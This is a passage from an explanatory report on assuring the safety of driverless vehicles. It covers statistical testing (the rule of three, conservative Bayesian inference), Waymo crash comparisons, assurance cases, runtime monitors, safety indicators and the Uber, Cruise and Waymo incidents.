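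Recordings also contain only one version of each event. If a driver waited at a junction, the recording does not show how the oncoming cars would have reacted had he pulled out. A learned simulator can generate a reaction, but Ma and colleagues explain that this does not establish what would really have happened. This is a serious weakness when developers test a new driving policy, because it takes the vehicle into situations that the recorded drivers avoided.

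The simulator may also fail in the same situations as the driving system if the two share data or internal representations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safe World Models* that a simulator's value as evidence depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system under test. For example, if the recordings used to train both contain few people in dark clothing at dusk, the detector may miss such people and the simulator may rarely generate them. The vehicle could then pass its tests without the problem being found.

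An example with invented figures shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the detector persistently misses one kind of pedestrian, who makes up one in 1,000 of the people on the route. If the simulator generates this kind at the true rate, 10,000 simulated encounters will include about ten of them, and the chance of including none is about 1 in 22,000. If it generates them at a hundredth of the true rate, the chance of including none is about 90 per cent. The developers would then probably see no failures from this cause and could wrongly conclude that the detector has no such weakness.

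Wang and colleagues note that engineers can state the assumptions under which a physics simulator is valid, while a learned simulator's validity depends on its data and on how well it generalises. An engineer can read Ivanov and colleagues' lidar formula and see that it omits reflections, but can't inspect a neural network in the same way. The shuttle's developers could reduce the problem by training the simulator on recordings from another fleet, and by comparing how often it generates dark clothing, wheelchairs or skateboards with how often they appear in surveys of the route. They could also use a physics simulator as a second check. Agreement between the two would be useful but not conclusive, since Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that simulators can produce similar results that don't match physical ones. None of these tests will include a kind of pedestrian that is missing from both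 fleets' recordings, the survey and the engineers' scripts.

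## How much confidence testing and road miles can give

Driving the real route can reveal a kind of pedestrian that nobody simulated, if the shuttle meets enough people. It has to meet more people if the developers need to rule out a rarer failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose the shuttle fails in a share p of its encounters, and each encounter is an independent trial. The probability of getting through n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the developers see no failures, they can reject any p that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p they cannot reject satisfies

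(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The calculation for the faster shuttle allowed one persistent miss per 10,000 pedestrians, so its developers need about 30,000 encounters without such a miss. At 100 encounters a day, that would take one shuttle 300 days. If one persistent miss occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the developers need about 47,000 encounters with no second miss.

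Even a detector twice as good as required, with a true failure rate of one in 20,000, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing this test of 30,000 encounters without a failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that the system is 95 per cent likely to meet the bound, which also depends on what the developers had reason to believe before the test.

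The same rule applies to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the figure Kalra and Paddock published at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Driving that far without a death would show only that a driverless fleet is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a death rate 20 per cent lower would take about 5 billion miles, during which a fleet that only just met that target would cause about 43 deaths.

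*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the usual requirement for highly critical computer systems at less than one failure in a billion demands. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion demands without a failure, so most of the confidence has to come from understanding the design.

### Adding what engineers know about the design

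Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines a test record with evidence about the design. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor has to state a complete probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. Zhao and colleagues object that nobody has grounds for so much detail, and that with few or no failures the invented detail can determine the result. Their version asks for three numbers:

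- ε, the engineering goal, a failure rate that the developers tried to achieve
- θ, their confidence before road testing that they achieved it
- a lowest credible failure rate, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect.

Infinitely many distributions fit these numbers, and CBI uses the one least favourable to the claim. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most p, which is higher than ε. After n trials without a failure, the least favourable distribution has all of θ at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. The rest is just above p, where a bad system is most likely to survive the test. Bayes' theorem then gives a confidence of

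θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the claim is that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers were in 2013, and the engineering goal is a death rate 100 times lower. The first and third figures below are theirs, and the other two follow from the same formula.

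| Confidence before testing that the goal is met (θ) | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The vehicle needs a quarter of RAND's distance if prior confidence is strong, and almost twice RAND's distance if it is weak. The last row shows a risk in the method: if engineers persuade a reviewer to accept 95 per cent confidence at the start, no test driving is required. The reviewer's main job is therefore to check the reasons for θ.

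Zhao and colleagues suggest taking those reasons from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. The share of similar systems that later proved free of faults gives a starting value for θ, and simulation without failures can raise it. A proof about the shuttle's braking would also raise θ, but only as far as the proof's assumptions are credible.

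A verified braking monitor cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from the world model, so high prior confidence that planning errors are rare is easier to justify than the same confidence about persistent misses. If the detector's developers could justify 80 per cent confidence that it persistently misses at most one person in 100,000, they would need about 17,000 encounters instead of 30,000.

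Under CBI, a single failure greatly increases the mileage needed. To claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor who starts with every failure rate equally likely needs 1.15 billion miles. An assessor using CBI with 90 per cent prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles. After a death, the least favourable belief is that a vehicle meeting the goal would be almost incapable of causing one, so the death is strong evidence that the vehicle does not meet it.

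CBI also cannot support a claim better than the engineering goal, no matter how long the system runs without failure. A belief that is cautious for one question can be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable distribution for a bound on the failure rate gives misleadingly good answers if an assessor reuses it to calculate the expected rate.

The number of failure-free miles needed is more manageable for farm and factory robots that work away from the public. If the claim is one failure in 1,000 miles, the goal is one in 10,000 and θ is 90 per cent, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough.

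### Learning from a limited deployment

A developer who needs hundreds of millions of miles can collect them only by deploying. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that uncertainty about safety is a reason not to deploy, yet only deployment can resolve it. The paper proposes that developers first show that the expected level of safety is acceptable, then rely on engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a sound safety culture while the data accumulate.

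Bishop and colleagues have a more mathematical version, called "confidence bootstrapping". According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), it uses CBI to calculate a minimum chance of no failures over a limited future period. The developer limits early operation, and the minimum rises as safe operation continues.

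A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose the shuttle's developers are 80 per cent sure that the detector has no persistent blind spot at all. If it does have one, they have no idea how often it will matter. Before the first encounter, they cannot promise more than an 80 per cent chance of safety for any period, since the blind spot might cause a failure at once. After n encounters without a failure, let y be the chance that a detector with a blind spot would have got this far. The chance that the next n encounters are also free of failures is

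(0.8 + 0.2y²) / (0.8 + 0.2y).

Whatever the value of y, this is at least 94 per cent, because a blind spot serious enough to cause a failure soon would probably have caused one already. For the next n/10 encounters, the minimum is 99 per cent. The operator could start with one slow shuttle on a quiet path and add vehicles in proportion to the number of encounters completed without a failure. This limits how many people a bad detector puts at risk, but it does not protect the first ones.

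### When past miles stop counting

These calculations assume independent trials and a constant failure rate. On a campus, the trials are not independent because many encounters involve the same people. If the 30,000 encounters consist of ten with each of 3,000 regular users, and the detector either always or never detects a given person, the developers have only 3,000 independent trials. Their upper bound on the failure rate is then one in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000.

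A changed operational profile can weaken the evidence just as much. Suppose 600 of the 30,000 encounters happened after dark. Those 600 alone support no tighter bound than one failure in 200 encounters. If winter raises the share of encounters after dark from 2 to 30 per cent, the overall failure rate could be as high as one in 670 and still be consistent with the failure-free record.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much a vehicle's safety record still counts when it moves to a new city. In their example, a vehicle has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the vehicle meets its engineering goal, this is just enough to claim that it is as safe as human drivers. If the developers are certain that it will be at least as safe in City B, the claim carries over. If they are 99 per cent sure, they need another 19 million miles. If they are 80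 per cent sure, they need about 170 million, more than the original claim required in City A, because their confidence in the engineering goal applied to City A and only the 80 per cent belief connects it to City B.

The same figures apply to a new software version, so a developer who is 80 per cent sure that an update did no harm would still have to repeat most of the work. Past a certain point, a longer record in City A makes the requirement for City B stricter, because an extremely good record makes it more plausible that conditions in City A were unusually favourable.

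The records may also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows the planned action or intervenes. A log might record four errors in 50,000 decisions but not whether each was a needless intervention or a missed danger. They find that using such a log can produce dangerously optimistic claims even when engineers assume the worst about the missing details. A safe outcome after an intervention also doesn't prove that the intervention was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on their simulation.

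### What driverless fleets have recorded

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, close to RAND's historical figure. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so that mileage is enough to compare some outcomes meaningfully.

The most detailed independent analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. A rate ratio below 1 in the table means Waymo had fewer crashes per mile. If the interval includes 1, the data are not enough to tell which is safer.

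| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

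The overall reduction of 68 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the figures for pedestrians and cyclists, the groups most relevant to the shuttle, support almost no conclusion. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

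Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times as many miles and also leaves out freeways. In the table below, the first three pairs of counts and all the intervals are calculated from Waymo's published rates and totals, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
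| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury in a motorcycle crash | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

If the benchmark is sound, Waymo's record on injuries to pedestrians and cyclists is now clearly better than human drivers'. But these intervals account only for chance, so an error in the benchmark could easily be larger than the intervals.

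### The dispute over the human benchmark

During the period IIHS studied, federal rules required Waymo to report even scratches, while human drivers often do not report more serious crashes. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes involving human drivers, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported (Axios, *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, 2026). To account for this difference, Teoh and colleagues read every report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

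The result depends heavily on which crashes are judged reportable to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in the sample. Teoh and colleagues classed 25 as reportable, 39 as maybe reportable and 308 as not reportable. They counted the first two groups and found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers. Counting only the 25 would make it 88 per cent fewer, and counting all 372 would make it 83 per cent more. The last comparison would be unfair because it would count even scratches for Waymo but only police-reported crashes for human drivers. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68 per cent of the crashes they had classed as reportable, 42 per cent of those classed as maybe reportable and 16 per cent of the rest.

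Waymo's benchmark increases the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For San Francisco, the result is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles by human drivers. IIHS's figure, which covers the whole urban area without correcting for underreporting, is 1.27. Underreporting explains a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the fivefold difference must come from the choice of streets and other differences in method. Waymo has fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers under both benchmarks, by 76 per cent using IIHS's figures and 90 per cent using Waymo's.

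Mismatched units can also distort comparisons with human drivers. Waymo warns that comparing its crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are, because American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average and the human rate counts each crash once.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". One stricter test is a comparison with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the insurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all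 human drivers and 90 per cent lower than for those in recent models, so newer equipment accounts for little of the gap.

Professional drivers would be another demanding benchmark. The organisation Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the claim. Waymo's published driverless miles include none in New York, so any such comparison mixes differences between cities with differences between drivers. Waymo's count also includes only about three serious crashes, so a small change in the definition of "serious" could alter the result.

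Waymo's injury figures are also lower because some of its cars have no occupants who could be hurt. In IIHS's sample, 31 of the 64 vehicles were empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

### Outcomes that are still too rare

Neither dataset can yet support a firm claim about deaths. IIHS found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles it studied. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of none. Over 271.3 million miles, it would average about six, and the chance of two or fewer would still be 6 per cent. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical test of deaths, and it counts them together with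 serious injuries.

Serious injuries are too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers in a city where it has only recently started operating. Waymo had none in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but the human benchmark rate implies only about two over that distance, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of the same record. Waymo also has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and its cities get little snow.

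Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for other companies because, Axios reports, those companies do not publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes worth reporting at Cruise, which has since stopped operating driverless cars, but lacked the mileage to calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report. This comparison can identify a weakness at junctions, for example, but it does not measure how often a fleet crashes.

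Even Waymo's figures combine miles from different software releases, because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. The company relies on its safety case to decide whether a new release is ready. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

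### A number for the whole argument

Road miles and encounters give confidence in individual claims, such as the limit on persistent misses. Deciding to deploy requires confidence in the whole argument, which some researchers have proposed calculating from a number assigned to each claim.

Confidence in separate claims is difficult to combine into confidence in the whole case, because the result depends on how the doubts are related. Suppose the shuttle's case depends on 20 claims, all of which have to be true, and reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 36 per cent. If all the doubts come from one source, such as a single survey of who uses the campus, it could be as high as 95 per cent. If no two claims can be false together, it could be zero.

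Some methods combine confidence in individual claims using weighted averages or more elaborate rules. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway at NASA examined published proposals and constructed counterexamples in which the methods gave implausible results. They also found that proponents usually offered one example with a sensible answer and did not test the methods on real projects. A simple average can hide a serious gap. If reviewers are 98 per cent confident in each of four claims and 10 per cent confident in a fifth, that the detector finds people in dark clothing, the average is about 80 per cent. But if the shuttle is safe only when all five claims are true, confidence that it is safe cannot exceed 10 per cent.

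Bloomfield and Rushby prefer verbal ratings to numbers, but in *Assurance 2.0* they see a use for Bayesian belief networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another) in trying out different assumptions. A reviewer could use one to find out which doubts would change the conclusion, without treating the final percentage as a measurement.

### Judging the doubts that remain

Bloomfield and Rushby would instead accept a case when it is "indefeasible", meaning that the developers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some residual doubts are allowed if people have examined them and decided to accept them.

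To meet the criterion, the developers must search for defeaters and defeat each one, either by showing that the objection is mistaken or by changing the system or the case. For the claim about persistent misses, one defeater is that the 30,000 encounters involved the same few thousand students. The developers could answer it by recording until they have 30,000 different people. Another is that the recordings include hardly any wheelchair users after dark, which they could answer with staged tests or by ending the service at dusk. They might accept a residual doubt about people in carnival costumes because the shuttle does not run on carnival day.

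Bloomfield and Rushby also propose a "countercase", a complete assurance case for the opposite conclusion. A second team would try to argue, with evidence, that the shuttle is unsafe. This protects against wishful thinking better than asking the original team to list its own mistakes, especially if the second team can collect new data.

Indefeasibility is hard to apply because no test shows that the search for defeaters has gone far enough, and two competent reviewers can disagree about which doubts are credible. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* lists measuring confidence and managing residual doubts among the remaining limitations of Assurance 2.0. Reviewers have to judge residual doubts together as well as one at a time, because the risks can add up. If the developers accept 30 doubts, each with a 1 per cent chance of making the shuttle unsafe, the combined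 chance could be as high as 30 per cent.

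## Monitoring the assumptions after deployment

The shuttle's developers can keep investigating some of their remaining doubts once it carries passengers. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether an assumption or safety limit still holds, and it can stop the shuttle within seconds. Fleet statistics take weeks or months to reveal a problem, but they can reveal one that no single vehicle would detect.

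### What a vehicle can check while driving

| Check | What the monitor compares | Example for the shuttle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the vehicle inside its ODD? | Measured conditions with the ODD's limits | Snow has started to fall | A condition that nobody listed, such as glare from a wet road |
| Do the inputs look familiar? | New images with the training and calibration data | A person in a carnival costume | A familiar-looking image that the network misreads |
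| Do the sensors agree? | One sensor's objects with another's | The lidar detects an object where the camera finds an empty road | A person whom both sensors miss |
| Does the planned action keep a safe margin? | The plan with the stopping distance | The gap to a pedestrian falls below 8.5 metres at 5 metres per second | A person who is missing from the world model |

The ODD may have no exact boundary, so checking it can be harder than it looks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. Some ODD monitors therefore compare quantities such as speed and weather with fixed limits, while others use the range and distribution of the network's data. The two kinds can disagree. After a shower, for example, the shuttle's rain gauge may read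 zero while the camera faces glare that was absent from its training data.

A safety argument also has to cover what the vehicle does after detecting that it has left its ODD. In an example about automated trucks running between depots, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* has separate claims that the truck classifies conditions such as snowfall correctly and that it recognises when they are outside the ODD. A possible further claim is that this recognition leads to a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as a controlled stop, since the first two claims could be true even if the truck kept driving.

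Engineers can use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to check whether the image looks familiar. Familiar images usually come back almost unchanged, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction raises an alarm. Jha and colleagues consider such checks prudent but note that changing a few pixels can often defeat them. The meaning of an alarm for safety is also unclear. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an unfamiliar image of a stop sign, from which engineers cannot tell how far a guarantee against collisions still applies.

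A safety case that relies on a monitor also needs evidence that the monitor works correctly. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) lists four difficulties: sensor readings do not fully reveal the system's state, the system and its sensors behave partly at random, the monitor has limited time and memory, and the monitor is itself safety-critical. The paper shows how to verify that a monitor raises an alarm for exactly those sequences of readings that a probabilistic model classifies as unsafe. This rules out errors in the monitor's logic, but not errors in the model.

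Even a very low false-alarm rate can cause many unnecessary stops. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, a shuttle stops needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 250 shuttles running ten hours a day makes about 90 needless stops a day. Engineers can require several consecutive alarms before the shuttle reacts, but this delays its response to real problems. If a rain monitor averages its readings over a minute, the shuttle travels 300 metres in that time while still relying on the old assumption.

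To respond to an alarm, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a capable learned controller to a simpler one that engineers have verified. They also recommend that perception software report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the planner does not use an unreliable estimate as if it were certain. The simpler controller still needs information about where it is safe to stop.

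### Independent and integrated monitors

Jha and colleagues call a monitor independent if it has its own sensing and makes little reference to the main system's plan, such as an emergency brake that responds directly to radar. Such a monitor has a narrow task, so engineers may be able to build it entirely from conventional software. But it can work against a good plan. If the car moves over to give a cyclist more room, an independent lane-keeping monitor might steer the car back towards the cyclist.

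An integrated monitor examines the plan several moments ahead, so it needs a detailed world model. Building a separate world model for the monitor leads to the same choice as with end-to-end systems, between accepting false alarms and assuring a second learned model. The second learned model would probably receive less funding and testing than the first. Jha and colleagues therefore prefer an integrated monitor that shares the main system's world model, or at least most of its sensors and software, and they focus on making that model accurate. They would still use independent monitors for last-second braking and for checking the ODD.

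A monitor that shares the world model also inherits its errors. Suppose the shuttle's detector persistently misses one pedestrian in 10,000. The monitor will approve the plan every time this happens, because the world model shows a clear road. A separate radar monitor that misses one pedestrian in 100 would reduce the joint miss rate to one in a million if its misses were independent of the detector's. If it misses 30 per cent of the people whom the detector misses, perhaps because both tend to miss people who are half hidden, the joint rate is about one in 33,000. These figures are invented, but they show why the radar monitor is useful even though it is a much worse detector.

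### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A proof usually depends on several assumptions, and most monitors can only estimate whether each one holds. Ruchkin and colleagues combine these estimates in three steps:

1. Engineers verify the system and write down, as a logical formula, which combinations of assumptions are enough for safety.
2. They build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it, so that when it reports 90 per cent confidence, the assumption is true about 90 per cent of the time.
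3. They combine the monitors' outputs according to the formula.

If the shuttle's braking proof needs both accurate distances and good grip, the simplest way to combine the monitors' confidences in them, M₁ and M₂, is to multiply them. With 95 per cent confidence in the distances and 90 per cent in the grip, the result is 85.5 per cent. If either of two sensors would be enough, the combined confidence is M₁ + M₂ − M₁M₂.

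Both formulas assume independence, which matters much more in the "either" case. In the braking example, the probability that both assumptions hold is between 85 and 90 per cent however they are related, so the formula's 85.5 per cent is close. For two sensors that each work 99 per cent of the time, the chance that neither works is one in 10,000 if they fail independently, but can be as high as one in 100 if fog disables both.

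Calibration errors in the monitors also affect their combined confidence. If each monitor's confidence is wrong by at most e, then under Ruchkin and colleagues' conditions a combined confidence of x guarantees a probability of at least (x − e)² that both assumptions hold. With e at 5 percentage points, a combined confidence of 90 per cent guarantees a probability of only about 72 per cent, and one of 50 per cent guarantees only about 20 per cent.

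One test used an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a state that the proof covered, and the other estimated whether recent readings fitted the model of its motion. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66 at separating safe from unsafe outcomes, and the product of their estimates scored only 0.82. In its worst confidence band, the product overstated the chance of safety by an average of 18 percentage points. Squaring the product removed this overconfidence on average, but the typical calibration error rose from 11 to 24 points because the squared estimates of safety were too low.

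Ruchkin and colleagues measure overconfidence separately because it leads to missed alarms. A missed alarm does not cause a crash by itself, but the vehicle keeps relying on a proof whose conditions are false. The safety case has to count this:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm while the assumptions hold) + P(a violation with no alarm) + P(harm after an alarm).

Suppose heavy rain makes the shuttle's distance errors too large on one trip in 50, and the rain monitor misses 5 per cent of these trips. The proof then leaves one trip in 1,000 uncovered. Unless the developers have other evidence about those trips, they have to add the full one in 1,000 to their upper bound on the risk. The last term accounts for the harm that stopping can do. Ruchkin and colleagues treat false alarms as safe, which is reasonable for a slow underwater vehicle but less so for a shuttle with standing passengers.

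### Safety performance indicators

Runtime monitors protect one vehicle at a time. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) to check whether a claim still holds for the fleet. An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that crossing the threshold means the claim is false, but that a claim can be false even if no indicator crosses its threshold.

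The shuttle might have these indicators, with invented thresholds:

| Claim in the case | Indicator | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stops at least one metre short of pedestrians | Stops closer than one metre | Any | Lagging |
| People enter the path faster than 3 metres per second on at most one trip in 10,000 | Trips with such a runner | Two in 30 days | Leading |
| The brakes deliver at least 2.5 m/s² | Deceleration measured in hard stops | Any stop below 2.5 m/s² | Leading |
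| The world model rarely places pedestrians more than half a metre too far away | Encounters in which later, closer readings show a larger error | One in 1,000 | Leading |

A lagging indicator counts incidents that have already happened, while a leading indicator is meant to give warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. Developers have considerable freedom in choosing the thresholds, since the standard also lets the author of a safety case define what "safe" means, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes.

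Feedback from the runner indicator can be slow. One shuttle makes 1,200 trips in 30 days. If the claim is true and runners arrive at random, two will appear in the same 30 days only about once in 150 periods, so false alarms are rare. But if runners are ten times as common as claimed, the indicator crosses its threshold in only a third of periods. A larger fleet would collect data faster but would also expose more people to risk in the meantime. Counting people who move faster than 2.5 metres per second would give an earlier but less direct warning.

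Persistent misses are harder to count, because a vehicle does not log a pedestrian it never detected. Developers would have to find these misses another way, such as by running a slower but better detector on stored recordings or by reading reports from passengers.

Ratiu and colleagues look for gaps of this kind with "meta-SPIs". One counts losses that occurred even though no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. If the shuttle hits someone while every indicator about perception and braking is normal, the developers are measuring the wrong things. Ratiu and colleagues also list possible responses to a crossed threshold, from lowering speeds and shrinking the service area to grounding the fleet, and acknowledge that any of them may come too late. Their argument pattern is early work, and they give no data on how well a set of SPIs has predicted harm.

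### Updating the case automatically

When an indicator shows that a claim is false or engineers change the software, someone has to work out which parts of the assurance case no longer hold. Doing this by hand is slow and error-prone.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) automates part of updating an assurance case for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in order, slows down if radiation passes one threshold, and stops for retrieval if radiation passes a higher one. The paper models this behaviour in PRISM, the probabilistic model checker used in the TaxiNet analysis. When an engineer edits and saves the list of properties to check, a plugin reruns PRISM and writes a new GSN argument. Each property becomes a goal, with its formal definition as context and PRISM's result as the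 solution.

The plugin keeps outdated results out of the argument but, like Isabelle, it does not check whether the model's numbers are realistic. If the assumed probability that the robot strays into a forbidden zone is too low, the new argument will be wrong too. The team plans to check these inputs during operation. If an assumption were violated, its goal would be marked "reopened", and a cost estimate attached to each goal would help engineers decide which evidence to replace first. So far the team has built only the design-time stage, and engineers still add the links to future monitors by hand.

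Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, connected an assurance case to live data, although only from a simulated underwater vehicle. The case includes a goal about the reliability of the obstacle sensors. A conventional analysis of hardware failures supports one part of this goal. The other part depends on a rule that the six values in each obstacle reading, such as distance and depth, must lie within fixed ranges. Software checks this rule every 50 milliseconds. If a value is out of range, that part of the case becomes invalid, and the vehicle can move to a safe state in response.

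The rule catches readings outside the allowed range, but it accepts a plausible wrong reading, such as 40 metres for an obstacle that is really 10 metres away. It also does not check when a reading was taken. The model's default values are all zero, which is within every range, so a sensor that never reported anything would pass. The software evaluates the assurance case 20 times a second, but frequent evaluation does not make up for these gaps in the rule.

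Wei and colleagues also compared how long each method took for a navigation unit. An engineer working entirely by hand needed 1,143 minutes, one using general modelling tools needed 502, and one using the team's own tool needed 105. The manual time excludes the runtime steps, which were impossible with paper documents. But only one engineer used each method, so differences between the three engineers may explain part of the gap.

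### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The timeline that Jha and colleagues quote from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, shows that the sensors had detected her in good time:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
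| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it never established that she was crossing the road. The design assumed that an object keeps its label long enough for the software to work out its path. The NTSB also found that the environment model left out pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

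A monitor could have detected this problem by checking for an object that stays near the vehicle's path while its label keeps changing, which is a reason to slow down whatever the object is. The car also had an independent monitor, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving. Volvo's later simulations suggested that it would have prevented the crash in most of the simulated versions. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system active and changed its own software to retain an object's earlier positions when the label changes.

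On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her. According to Cruise's recall report, the software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over. It dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise had assumed that moving out of traffic after a crash reduces the risk, and that the software would know what kind of crash had occurred. A monitor using the same world model would probably have approved the manoeuvre, because the model contained no person under the car. An independent sensor beneath the vehicle might have detected her. A simpler rule might also have prevented the manoeuvre by keeping the car stationary after it hit anything that could be a person, until a human had checked. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them stationary after similar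 crashes. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a school bus that was letting children off. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

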